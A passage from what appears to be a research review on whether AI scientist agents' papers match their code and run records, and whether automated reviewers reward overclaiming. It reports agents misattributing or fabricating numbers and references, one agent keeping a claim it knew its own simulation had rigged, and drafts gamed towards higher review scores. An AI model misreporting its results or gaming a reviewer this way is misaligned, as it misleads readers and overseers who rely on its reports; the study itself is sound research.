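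Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, compared real and planted mismatches between papers and their code. They collected 92 real cases from reports by people who had tried to use or reproduce the work, and had a language model create 543 planted ones. Something was missing from the paper or the code in 45% of the real cases but only 22% of the planted ones. The best of 22 models found 46.7% of the real cases, and the models had particular trouble with details that the paper left out. Selective reporting is also an omission, so a checker's score on planted errors may overstate how well it detects selective reporting.

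### Re-examining the verdicts on 135 papers

In the *Into the Unknown* audit, GPT-6 Astra graded 135 papers four times each, and the benchmark's team released all 540 judgments. Alfaqeeh and colleagues combined the four gradings of each paper and examined the verdict on each integrity criterion. The papers failed 469 of 2,376 criteria, or 20%, but 84% of papers failed overall because each had to pass all its criteria, about 18 on average.

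| What the criterion checked | Share failed |
|---|---|
| Whether the code matches the paper | 52% |
| Whether reported numbers trace to the records | 38% |
| Whether the paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| Whether the agent followed its stated method | 27% |
| Whether the agent ran what it claims to have run | 26% |
| Whether the paper treats baselines honestly | 8% |
| Whether the paper reports results selectively | 5% |
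| Whether the code contains hard-coded results | 1% |

Many failures were discrepancies in details. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine. The 5% figure for selective reporting may be too low, because it includes only cases that the judge noticed, and omissions are hard to notice.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

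To find out where unsupported numbers came from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and checked each against the agent's files. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the result the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the files only in connection with something else, and six did not appear at all.

The 47 misplaced numbers make up 89% of the 53 unsupported ones. But the sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had matched to a source. Weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in those papers lowers the estimated share to 81%.

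Some cases are clear misattributions. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the files record that score for the baseline. Others reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one seed's result as the average of several. Another reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the only matching figure in the files was a step's running time of 1.57 seconds.

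That last match may be a coincidence, and the team's data suggest that coincidences are common. The team added seven to the last decimal place of 1,351 reported numbers, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would probably match something too, and the annotators would then have labelled it as coming from the wrong source. The four-in-five figure therefore shows that searching the files for a number won't expose most unsupported claims, but it is weaker evidence that agents misattribute numbers more often than they invent them.

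### What a kappa of 0.89 means

Two people separately labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 45 (93.8%). Raw agreement can be misleading, because people who label carelessly still agree some of the time. If two annotators each approved 90% of claims at random, they would both approve 81% and both reject 1%, for a total agreement of 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

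Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With observed agreement of 93.8%, the reported kappa of 0.89 implies chance agreement of about 43%, since (0.938 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) = 0.89. By convention, researchers call a kappa above 0.8 "almost perfect" agreement.

The kappa of 0.89 includes four labels that one annotator changed after a review found that the originals broke the written rules. With the original labels, kappa was 0.75, although the other annotator had independently chosen the revised label in all four cases. When the annotator who made those changes relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, kappa was only 0.56. Both annotators belonged to the research team. A high kappa shows that two people applied the rules in the same way, but both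 could still have made the same mistake.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built an automatic checker. It looks for a reported number in the result files, then compares the words around it in the paper with the label on the matching entry. It certifies the number only if the two share enough words and ten slightly altered versions of the number all match less well. Labels from papers that the team had not used to develop the checker show how it performed:

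| Checker's verdict | People traced the number to the right result | People did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| Not certified | 19 | 12 | 31 |

Certified numbers were nearly always sound, but most uncertified numbers were too, so treating an uncertified number as false would usually be wrong. After weighting, people could trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in this sample and 72% in the earlier one. The checker often failed to certify sound numbers because a sentence contained several figures or a log entry had a vague label.

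FabScore classed 21.2% of claims as fabricated and could not verify another 28.8%. The two figures should not be added together to conclude that half of all claims were false, because some of the unverified claims may be true.

An audit that checks only a few numbers per paper may reach a different result from one that checks them all. The judge in *Into the Unknown* had an average of 2.4 criteria per paper for tracing numbers, and Claude Opus 5.5 failed only 14% of them. The automatic checker tried to trace every number in eight of the model's papers and certified 14%, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5 may have been less careful with numbers outside its headline results, but many of the uncertified numbers could be correct, and nobody has labelled enough of them to tell.

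### A judge that passed twice as many papers

An LLM judge can be consistent without being right. GPT-6 Astra's four gradings agreed on 90% of criteria, so grading again with the same model would change little. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and rubrics, but in different software and with different access to the files. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six.

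The judges agreed on 22 of the 30 papers. Of the other eight, Opus 5.5 passed seven and GPT-6 Astra passed one. If the judges were equally lenient, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the doubling alone is only weak evidence that Opus 5.5 is more lenient. The verdicts on individual criteria are stronger evidence, since the share of criteria that Opus 5.5 failed in each paper was on average 5.4 percentage points lower (p = 0.014).

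The judges agreed 81.2% of the time on integrity criteria. Because most criteria pass, chance alone would produce about 70% agreement, so kappa is only 0.38.

| Who developed the agent | Papers | Criteria failed by GPT-6 Astra | Criteria failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

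Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the pass rates. Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between groups could be due to chance. Nobody checked the disagreements by hand, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. The doubling also can't be applied to all 135 papers, because the team deliberately included some that had passed in the sample.

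Counts from human reviewers are also uncertain. In *FARS* (2026), 55 volunteer researchers reviewed 140 papers by the FARS system, with access to its code, logs and raw output. They flagged integrity problems in 47 of 282 reviews (16.7%), covering 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%). Most papers had at least two reviewers, but at least 31 of the 39 flagged papers were flagged by only one. Some reviewers must therefore have missed problems or disagreed about what counted as one.

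FabScore found fabrication in only 10% of the FARS papers it checked. It looked for mismatches with the code, whereas the human reviewers also looked for invented references, false claims of novelty, mathematical errors and badly designed experiments. FabScore's sample had only 30 papers, so chance may also explain part of the gap between its result and the reviewers'.

### Error rates in papers by people

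An error rate for machine-written papers means little without one for human-written papers, which also contain errors. In the best-known example, the statcheck results, many of the errors were harmless, but 12.9% of articles had at least one that changed whether a result was statistically significant. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* found higher rates in another set of psychology articles, with a mismatch in 63.0% and one that changed significance in 20.5%.

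These errors tend to favour positive findings. Of the p-values reported as significant, 1.56% should have been non-significant, while 0.97% of those reported as non-significant should have been significant. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that this may be because authors round p-values down on purpose or fail to double-check results they expected, or because journals prefer papers whose errors happen to produce a significant result.

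statcheck makes mistakes of its own. It allows for rounding, so it accepts a test statistic of 2.0 with p < 0.05 even though the recalculated value is 0.055, because 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05. But it misses most results in tables and doesn't recognise corrections for multiple tests. In a set of 49 articles that people had also checked by hand, it read about two thirds of the results and reported a mismatch in 7.2% of them, compared with 4.3% in the manual check. Much of the gap arose because statcheck counts "p = 0.000" as an error.

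FabScore found a problem in 47.9% of machine-written papers, close to the 49.6% of psychology articles in which statcheck found one. The similar rates don't show that people and machines are equally reliable, because statcheck tests whether the numbers in an article agree with each other, while FabScore tests whether they agree with the code. An invented test result with a correctly calculated p-value would pass statcheck.

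Baumgärtner and Gurevych's data come closer to FabScore's test but still don't give a rate. They searched 171 reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a published paper, and verified 50 mismatches between paper and code, so at most 29% of those papers had a verified mismatch. The true rate could be much higher, because the researchers were trying to reproduce results, not list every mismatch, and the definition of a mismatch excluded ordinary bugs.

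### Looking for one standard applied to both

None of these audits checked both human and machine papers against their code and run records in the same way. All 144 papers in FabScore's sample had an AI system as the main or only author. The study of 936 agents rated how well the claims in human and machine papers matched their evidence, but its judges read only the text. Peters and Chin-Yee applied one standard to people and language models and found far more broad statements in the models' work, but they compared summaries of other people's research.

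Comparisons of overall quality don't supply the missing evidence. For *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts rated five machine-written and 15 human papers from one to five without knowing which were which. The team removed the original layouts so that formatting would not reveal who wrote each paper. This is a fair way to compare how good papers seem to expert readers, but an overclaim can make a paper seem better. The human papers were also highly cited, so they don't represent ordinary human work.

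A fair audit would compare human and machine-written papers from the same field with similar numbers of claims, require code and records for all of them, and hide the authorship from the judge. The records would be the hardest to get, because human researchers seldom publish their full logs. The audit would also need to compare papers at the same stage. Published human papers have been through their authors' own checks and peer review, whereas the FARS team deliberately released everything its system finished, including weak papers. Comparing the two would make machines look worse than comparing first drafts would. Using only the best of several machine-written papers, as some developers do, would make machines look better.

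The right human comparison also depends on the decision being made. Someone choosing whether to cite a machine-written paper needs to know how it compares with published papers in the field, while a laboratory deciding whether to delegate an experiment needs to know how often its own staff would make the same mistake.

### Human habits or a different problem

One view is that machine-written papers repeat familiar human faults and need the same remedies. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes a system that writes papers in many scientific fields, recommends that experts always check the code and claims in its output, as they should for papers by people. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compare the errors they found with the mostly accidental reporting errors in psychology. The high rates of spin in reports of clinical trials also support this view, since authors exaggerated null results long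 before language models existed.

The opposing view is that scale changes the problem even if the error rate stays the same. FARS produced 166 papers in 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. The 55 volunteers took about three weeks to review 140 of them, most only once or twice, and the other 26 received no reviews. If a field produced ten times as many papers at the same error rate, it would have ten times as many faulty papers, but probably far fewer than ten times as many people to check them. Automating the checks creates its own risk. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites a report that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference, and warns of a loop in which machines evaluate one another's papers.

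Machine-written papers also differ from human-written ones in accountability. A human author can answer questions about an experiment and has a reputation to lose, whereas an AI system has no career at stake and the person who started it may never have read the code. *FARS* therefore argues that reviewers can't assume good faith in machine-written papers as they usually would, and its reviewers had to check claims against the records. A named person could take responsibility for a machine-written paper, but only by doing much of that checking. A name alone doesn't guarantee accountability. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* mentions AI-generated articles published under the names of real researchers who had not written them.

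The two views are compatible, because the first concerns the kinds of error and the second concerns how many there are and who is responsible for them. The evidence for the first view is only partial without a direct comparison of error rates. The second view doesn't depend on machines being less accurate than people. Machine-written papers can be easier to audit because the system can save every result file as it works. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace individual numbers only because the benchmark had released those files, which readers of human papers seldom get.

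## Testing whether automated reviewers reward overclaiming

In many AI scientist systems, an automated reviewer is the first reader of a paper. If the reviewer gives stronger claims higher scores, a system that acts on those scores will produce more overclaims, even if nobody designed it to mislead. Marking overclaims down will have the opposite effect.

### An experiment that would answer the question

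Researchers would take papers whose evidence they know well and prepare several versions of each. The methods, tables and figures would stay the same, and only the claims would change. For the invented classifier, which averaged 71.6% against the baseline's 71.5%, the versions might be:

| Version | Claim in the abstract |
|---|---|
| Supported | "Five runs of each method do not show which is more accurate." |
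| Supported, reworded | "Over five runs each, neither method was clearly more accurate." |
| Overclaimed | "Our method improves accuracy." |
| Strongly overclaimed | "Our method sets a new standard for image classification." |

The control is a version of the paper reworded without strengthening its claims. A language model that strengthens a claim usually also changes the vocabulary, length and sentence structure, and a reviewer may respond to any of these. The main comparison is therefore between an overclaimed version and a reworded one from the same model, at about the same length. Each reviewer would score every version several times, because scores vary, and the researchers would compare scores within each paper so that differences in quality between papers cancel out.

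Experts in the field would also have to confirm that each overclaim goes beyond the evidence, and they may disagree. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes a test on papers edited so that their findings or conclusions no longer followed. The annotators who checked the edits disagreed most often about conclusions (40%) and findings (33%). One doubt was whether inserting the word "significant" made a statistical claim.

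No published study combines all these features, but several come close.

### Studies that exaggerated the claims

The closest test of overclaiming comes from Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*. They took 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and had a language model rewrite each abstract in six ways, leaving the rest of the paper unchanged. One rewrite exaggerated the novelty, contribution and impact, while the other five changed the style or emphasis. Seven automated reviewers then scored the papers on a ten-point scale, with randomness turned off so that the same text always received the same score.

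| Change to the abstract | Mean change in score, averaged over seven reviewers | Range between reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated claims | −0.05 | −0.18 to +0.01 |
| More complex vocabulary and sentences | −0.08 | −0.16 to +0.01 |
| Extra detail | −0.06 | −0.12 to −0.01 |
| Main points moved to prominent places | −0.08 | −0.22 to +0.01 |
| Emphasis on social value | −0.10 | −0.15 to +0.01 |
| Emphasis on effort and difficulty | −0.05 | −0.12 to +0.01 |

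On average, exaggeration did not raise scores. It lowered them no more than harmless rewording did, so the small fall in the first row is poor evidence that the reviewers recognised and penalised overclaims.

The overclaims were probably mild. The rewriting model was told to stay consistent with the paper, and the team discarded abstracts that differed too much from the originals. Twenty-one people with postgraduate degrees compared one example of each kind of edit with its original, and in 89% of their answers they judged the core content to be the same. The general-purpose reviewers, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-32B, are also much less capable than current models.

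Exaggeration raised the scores of papers that had started below a reviewer's average by 0.13 to 0.88 points, depending on the reviewer, and lowered the others by 0.04 to 0.54. Chen, Zeng and colleagues conclude that weak papers are especially easy to inflate, but regression to the mean could also explain the pattern. A score depends partly on quirks of wording unrelated to quality. Papers with unusually low scores often had unlucky wording, and any rewrite replaces the old quirks with new ones, so their scores tend to rise. The team argues that turning off randomness rules this out, but a rewritten abstract is a new text, so its score can still move back towards the average. Nearly every combination of reviewer and edit showed the same pattern, which suggests that much of it has little to do with overclaiming.

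The team also tried up to ten exaggerated wordings per paper on 93 of the papers, with three of the reviewers. About two thirds of the papers whose scores rose under at least one of these wordings had not gained from the standard one. Some of these gains would occur by chance, since one of ten attempts is likely to score well. The result still matters for any system that writes many drafts and keeps the one that scores highest.

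Earlier tests are less informative. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) exaggerated the novelty of 508 accepted papers, and GPT-4o's overall score fell by an insignificant 0.04 points. When GPT-4o acted as a meta-reviewer, weighing the paper together with its reviews and the authors' reply, its score rose by 0.08 to 0.47 points. This is weak evidence of a reward for exaggeration, because adding typing errors and disorganised text also raised the meta-reviewer's score, by 0.06 to 0.47 points. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) reports higher scores after researchers added exaggerated sentences to an abstract and conclusion, but the test covered a single article, with five reviews of each version.

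In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, an Oxford-led team (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of rewriting a paper's abstract: rewording it without changing its meaning, writing a new one that was faithful to the paper, and overclaiming. All three could raise the AI reviewer's scores, and the new faithful abstracts did so most often. Among papers that the AI reviewer had first rejected, overclaiming worked more often on those written by AI than on those written by people. The team was looking for wordings that scored well, so its results show how far rewriting can move a score, but not the effect of a typical overclaim.

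Other work confirms that AI reviewers respond to presentation. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) found that revising papers' presentation without changing their evidence raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that after a single automated rewrite of 60 papers, every AI reviewer tested raised more scores than it lowered.

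None of these studies fully separates the effect of overclaiming from that of better prose. Only the first team and the Oxford team compared overclaiming with other kinds of rewriting, and in both cases the versions differed in more than the strength of the claim. Overclaiming had no general advantage over the other kinds of rewriting in either comparison.

### Bold and cautious wording of the same results

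The most detailed study of wording, *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested the slightly different question of whether AI reviewers prefer bold or cautious descriptions of the same results. It used 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each whole paper in 12 ways, each time changing one feature in one of two directions. Five AI reviewers then scored every version, once with ordinary instructions and once with strict ones.

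The table gives the mean change from the original paper's score on a ten-point scale, averaged over the rewriting models, reviewers and instructions:

| Feature | First direction | Change | Opposite direction | Change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Emphasise comparisons and patterns | +0.29 | Play down the method's advantage | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty | State claims assertively | +0.19 | State claims cautiously | −0.35 | 0.54 |
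| Scope | Describe findings broadly | +0.14 | Tie findings to the settings tested | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions | Signpost them | +0.19 | Blend them into the text | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical style | More formal | +0.14 | Plainer | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | More sophisticated | +0.02 | Simpler | +0.01 | 0.01 |

More sophisticated prose (last row) made almost no difference to scores, while the three features concerning the strength of claims made the most. For each of those three, the bolder version outscored the cautious one for more than 100 of the 120 papers. Bolder wording about evidence raised the chance of a score of 6 (weak acceptance) or more by 13 percentage points compared with cautious wording. The gaps for evidence and novelty were also larger in ratings of soundness and contribution than in ratings of presentation, so the reviewers seem to have treated confident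 wording as a sign of better science.

The rewriting models had instructions to keep every claim within the evidence, even in the bold versions, so the study measures the reward for boldness among supported claims rather than for overclaiming. Some bold versions may still have overclaimed, because the automatic checks covered things such as citations, equations and code, while the accuracy of the claims depended on the rewriting model. Some of the penalty for caution may also be fair, because a paper that plays down its comparisons can leave a reviewer unsure what it found.

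For novelty and scope, the reviewers penalised caution more than they rewarded boldness. This is a problem for an honest system, because the evidence often requires it to limit a finding to the dataset and network tested, which lowered the score by almost 0.3 points in this experiment. A system that followed such scores would move towards the broadest wording its evidence allows, and the scores would not clearly deter it from going further.

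Stricter instructions did not remove the gap between scores for bold and cautious wording. They told the reviewer to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the gap for novelty was 0.61 points, compared with 0.47 under the ordinary instructions.

The reviewers differed a good deal. Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its scores for rewritten papers on average, while Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini reacted most strongly. Scores again tended to rise for low-scoring papers and fall for high-scoring ones, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may explain part of this. It can't explain the gaps in the table, because the rewrites in both directions started from the same papers.

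### Reviewing 117 papers with and without the run records

Researchers can test automated reviewers by changing a paper's wording to see what affects its score, or by comparing scores with run records to see whether high scores go to papers that deserve them. In ResearchArena, published in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues had three coding agents write 39 papers each across 13 fields of computer science, then assessed all 117 in three ways. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer calibrated to ICLR's scale, read only the manuscripts. The three coding agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code, logs and results. A pair of team members also inspected each paper with its files and reviews.

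| Agent | Score from the manuscript alone | Score with run records | Papers that did not match their records | Papers with fabricated references | Papers with too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Claude Code's papers scored about the same as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which scored 5.42, when judged on the manuscripts alone. But human inspection found that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference.

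The scores in the second column are not very informative even for human-written papers. The Stanford reviewer gave accepted ICLR papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. Human reviewers of the same 200 papers separated the two groups by 1.52 points. Zhang and colleagues also read the automated reviews and labelled each as favouring acceptance or rejection. They labelled the reviews of 52% of the rejected papers as favouring acceptance.

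Claude Code led Codex by 0.52 points on manuscripts alone but by only 0.09 when the reviewers had the records. This would be expected if the manuscript-only reviewer could not see the mismatches, which were six times as common in Claude Code's papers. But the two assessments also used different models and instructions, so the records may not account for the whole fall in scores. Luo's audit, described earlier, isolates the effect of access to records better because the same model judged each project with and without them.

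Scores also varied by field. For Codex, the manuscript-only reviewer scored papers from fields that need GPUs 0.61 points higher than the rest, while the reviewers with records scored them 0.03 points lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents write more polished papers in well-known fields such as computer vision, but that GPU experiments are harder to run correctly.

ResearchArena does not show that reviewers reward overclaiming. Kimi Code had by far the most mismatches and received the lowest scores from both kinds of reviewer. Both kinds also gave papers credit for honesty about negative results, which the team thinks human reviewers would not count as a strength. But a reviewer without records cannot tell a sound result from a plausible invented one. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers gave fabricated papers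 acceptance-level scores up to 82% of the time.

### When models judge their own work

AI scientist systems often use the same model to write a paper and to review it. The model may then rate its own writing above better work by others, a tendency called self-preference.

The study of bold and cautious wording allows a limited check of whether a reviewer favours its own rewrites, because GPT-5.5 was both a rewriter and a reviewer. With ordinary instructions, the six positive kinds of rewrite raised GPT-5.5's scores by an average of 0.09 points when it had written them itself and 0.17 points when Claude Opus 4.8 had. Most of the other reviewers also preferred Opus 4.8's versions, so this comparison gives no clear sign of favouritism.

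Self-preference and a preference for overclaiming would have different effects. If a model adds half a point to everything it has written, all its drafts gain equally, and the one that overclaims most has no advantage. The system may still stop revising too early or wrongly judge its paper better than a human one. Lenient self-checking, which was common in *Into the Unknown*, leads to overclaims more directly because the agent accepts its own claim without adequate evidence.

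*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on the model GLM-5.2 that designed a planning exercise meant to reveal students' misconceptions about cities. The agent tested the exercise on simulated data and reported an AUROC of about 0.71 as evidence that the exercise would be useful in classrooms. But it had set the strength of the effect in the simulation itself, so its model could "always 'win'". The agent conceded this in its own review but kept the headline claim.

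The same audit found no agent deliberately gaming the language model that graded its work, but the agents had little opportunity to do so because they never saw the grading criteria. A system can still produce inflated papers if another part of it chooses drafts by their scores.

### How scores enter a system

An AI scientist system can use review scores to choose among versions of a paper, guide revision, or train the model that writes the papers. Many systems do the first two.

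In *APRES* (2026), one model reviews a paper against a scoring rubric, another rewrites it, and the system continues from the best-scoring version. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026), a bioinformatics system, accepts a revision only if the overall score rises, or if the score stays the same and the aspect under revision improves without making any other worse. It runs 60 rounds of revision by default. Every tenth round, it also plans and runs new experiments, so a higher score may reflect more evidence as well as better wording.

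In *HLER* (2026), a system for empirical economics, the reviewer's comments guide the revision. Over 12 completed runs, the mean score rose from 4.8 for first drafts to 6.3 for final ones. Clarity rose most, by 2.1 points, while the credibility of the method for identifying causes rose by 1.4 and novelty by only 0.3. The reviewer often recommended further robustness checks, which can strengthen the evidence. But the same reviewer gave the advice and scored the final drafts, so part of the rise may mean only that the revisions suited this reviewer's scoring.

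In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to address this problem by adding a second AI reviewer that had given no advice. The second reviewer also scored later versions higher, so the gains were not limited to the first, but both reviewers may share a preference for confident wording. Advice from a reviewer produced larger gains than repeated self-revision with a fixed prompt. In an experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, however, papers revised with a reviewer's advice scored 0.04 points lower on average than papers that went through a second rewrite without it.

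A score can also serve as a training reward, which affects every paper the model writes afterwards rather than only the choice of draft for one paper. In *CycleResearcher* (2024), a model that simulates peer review scored several versions of each paper. The writing model was then trained to imitate the highest-scoring version and avoid the lowest-scoring one. The team repeated this over several rounds, each time with papers from the newly trained model.

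A higher review score doesn't show whether a paper's claims moved closer to its evidence or further from it. The clearest documented example of an effect on claims is still from the development of Miyai's team's system, when invented ablations raised review scores.

### What happens when a system keeps the best of 20 drafts

A simple model shows how much inflation a biased reviewer could introduce. Suppose the reviewer's score for a draft is

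score = quality + *b* × inflation + noise.

Quality is how good the research is, and inflation is how far the claims exceed the evidence. Noise is everything else that affects the score. The number *b* measures how much the reviewer rewards inflation. It is negative if the reviewer penalises inflation and zero if inflation makes no difference. We assume that quality, inflation and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1.

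With *b* = 0.5, the calculation takes three steps:

1. The variances add up, with inflation's multiplied by *b*², so the variance of the score is 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25. Its standard deviation is 1.5.
2. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, as in the earlier table of best runs.
3. Each ingredient's share of that lead is proportional to how strongly it moves the score. Quality rises by 1.87 × 1 / 1.5 = 1.24 standard deviations, and inflation by 1.87 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.62.

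The chosen draft is therefore both better and more inflated than the average draft. The inflation is easy to miss because anyone comparing the chosen draft with a typical one will find a real improvement.

| Reviewer's taste for inflation (*b*) | Gain in quality | Change in inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.32 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.30 | +0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | +0.62 |
| 1 | 1.08 | +1.08 |
| −0.5 | 1.24 | −0.62 |

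Under these assumptions, inflation always rises by *b* times as much as quality. Writing more drafts increases both. With 100 drafts and *b* = 0.5, quality rises by 1.67 and inflation by 0.84. More reliable scores also increase both, because averaging reviews reduces random error but not a bias that all the reviews share. If the system averages five independent reviews of each draft, which cuts the noise variance to a fifth, the best of 20 drafts gains 1.55 in quality and 0.78 in inflation.

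The balance between quality and inflation gets much worse when all the drafts describe the same experiments, because their quality then varies little while their wording can vary as much as before. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.2 and nothing else changes, choosing the highest-scoring of 20 drafts raises quality by only 0.07, in the original units, and inflation by 0.82. A system that writes 20 abstracts for one set of results and keeps the highest-scoring one is close to this case.

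Nobody has measured *b* for a working system. The study of exaggerated abstracts suggests an average near zero, and the study of bold and cautious wording suggests a positive value, at least while the claims stay within the evidence. Even if the average were zero, selection could still inflate some papers. For example, if *b* were 0.5 for half of all papers and −0.5 for the rest, selection would inflate the first half. The model also assumes that quality and inflation are unrelated. If a system makes stronger claims when its experiments are weaker, rewarding inflation will also tend to favour weaker research.

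Luo tested choices based on test scores and found that the experiments in a paper can go through a similar selection before any draft exists.

### A model of authors and reviewers who adapt to each other

The arithmetic above assumes that the reviewer's behavior is fixed. Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to explore what might happen to a research community if authors and reviewers both respond to incentives. Each author does either acceptance-oriented research, designed to do well in review, or exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Each reviewer either checks the important claims carefully or relies on easily observed signs of merit, which the model calls proxy review. People or AI systems could follow any of these strategies. Acceptance-oriented research might include overclaiming, but the model does not treat overclaiming separately.

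An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost of the research. In the main example, acceptance is worth 1, acceptance-oriented research costs 0.1 and exploratory research costs 0.2:

| Author's choice | Payoff under careful review | Payoff under proxy review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |

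Exploratory research has a payoff 0.10 higher than acceptance-oriented research when every review is careful, but 0.30 lower when every review uses proxies. If *y* is the share of proxy reviews, the advantage of acceptance-oriented research is −0.10 + 0.40*y*, which is positive when *y* is above 25%.

Reviewers face a similar choice. Acceptance-oriented papers are easy to produce, so a larger share of acceptance-oriented authors means more papers to review, which makes the time saved by proxy review more valuable. If *x* is that share, the advantage of proxy review is −0.20 + 0.40*x*, which is positive when *x* is above 50%.

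The better-rewarded strategy then spreads in each group, and the model has two stable outcomes. When both shares are below their thresholds, they shrink until nearly all research is exploratory and nearly all review is careful. When both are above, they grow until acceptance-oriented research and proxy review have taken over. If only one share is above its threshold, the result depends on the exact starting point and on which group adapts faster. Once the second outcome is in place, no one gains by switching strategy alone, because a careful reviewer does more work for less reward and an exploratory author has less chance of acceptance.

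In the example, 65% of submissions are accepted in both outcomes, so a count of publications would show no difference. If an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 to science once accepted and an exploratory paper is worth 1, the value per submission is 0.65 in the careful outcome and 0.39 in the other.

Liu and colleagues chose these inputs for illustration and did not estimate them from any conference. The model can't show how likely the bad outcome is or how soon it might arrive. Even the ranking of the two outcomes depends on the assumed value of an acceptance-oriented paper. If that value were 1.2 instead of 0.6, everyone's behavior would stay the same, but the second outcome would produce 0.78 per submission and become the better one.

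The trap also requires proxy review to improve the prospects of acceptance-oriented work, and the experiments on wording bear on this condition. If proxy reviewers accepted both kinds of research at the same rates as careful reviewers, authors would gain 0.10 more from exploratory research however many reviewers used proxies, so they would move to it. Reviewers' workload would then fall, and they would switch to careful review.

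### Reviewers that penalise overclaiming

The same selection could improve papers if the reviewer penalized inflation. With *b* = −0.5, choosing the highest-scoring of 20 drafts raises quality by the same 1.24 standard deviations but lowers inflation by 0.62. Using this reviewer's scores as a training reward would train the writing model to claim less.

Some evidence suggests that automated reviewers can avoid rewarding overclaiming. Exaggerating abstracts lowered their scores slightly on average, although harmless rewording also lowered them. The AI reviewers in ResearchArena gave credit for honest negative results, so a paper could earn credit without presenting a failure as a success.

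A penalty for overclaiming can make papers too cautious, because it favors drafts that claim less than the average draft. If most drafts overclaim, the chosen one will be closer to the truth, but if most are already accurate, it will understate its results. The heavily hedged paper on personality traits in Kirgis's study is an example of how cautious such a paper can become.

A reviewer can penalise only the overclaims it can detect. Suppose one draft about the invented classifier reports all ten runs and states in its abstract that the new method improves accuracy, although its table contradicts this. A second draft makes the same claim but leaves out seeds 3 and 5 of the new method, which puts the new method's mean a full point above the baseline's. A reviewer with only the manuscripts would mark down the first draft and might well prefer the second. Penalising visible overclaims could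 therefore encourage selective reporting.

A reviewer with access to the evidence is harder to satisfy by overclaiming. In *EviGraph* (2026), the reviewer receives the experiment files and is told to check, among other things, that the draft does not overstate its novelty. The system releases a paper only when the reviewer has no remaining objections and a separate check has traced every substantive claim and reported value to its source. If a serious problem remains after the last permitted revision, the system marks the run as incomplete.

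## Keeping a machine-written paper's claims within its evidence

Telling the writing model to be accurate is the simplest safeguard, but it isn't enough. As described earlier, Miyai's system invented results despite being told not to, and asking for accuracy made the summaries in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests broader. Such an instruction adds no information about the experiments, so if the model's input doesn't include the number of runs, the model can't report it reliably. The same prompt may also ask for a publishable paper, which encourages overclaiming.

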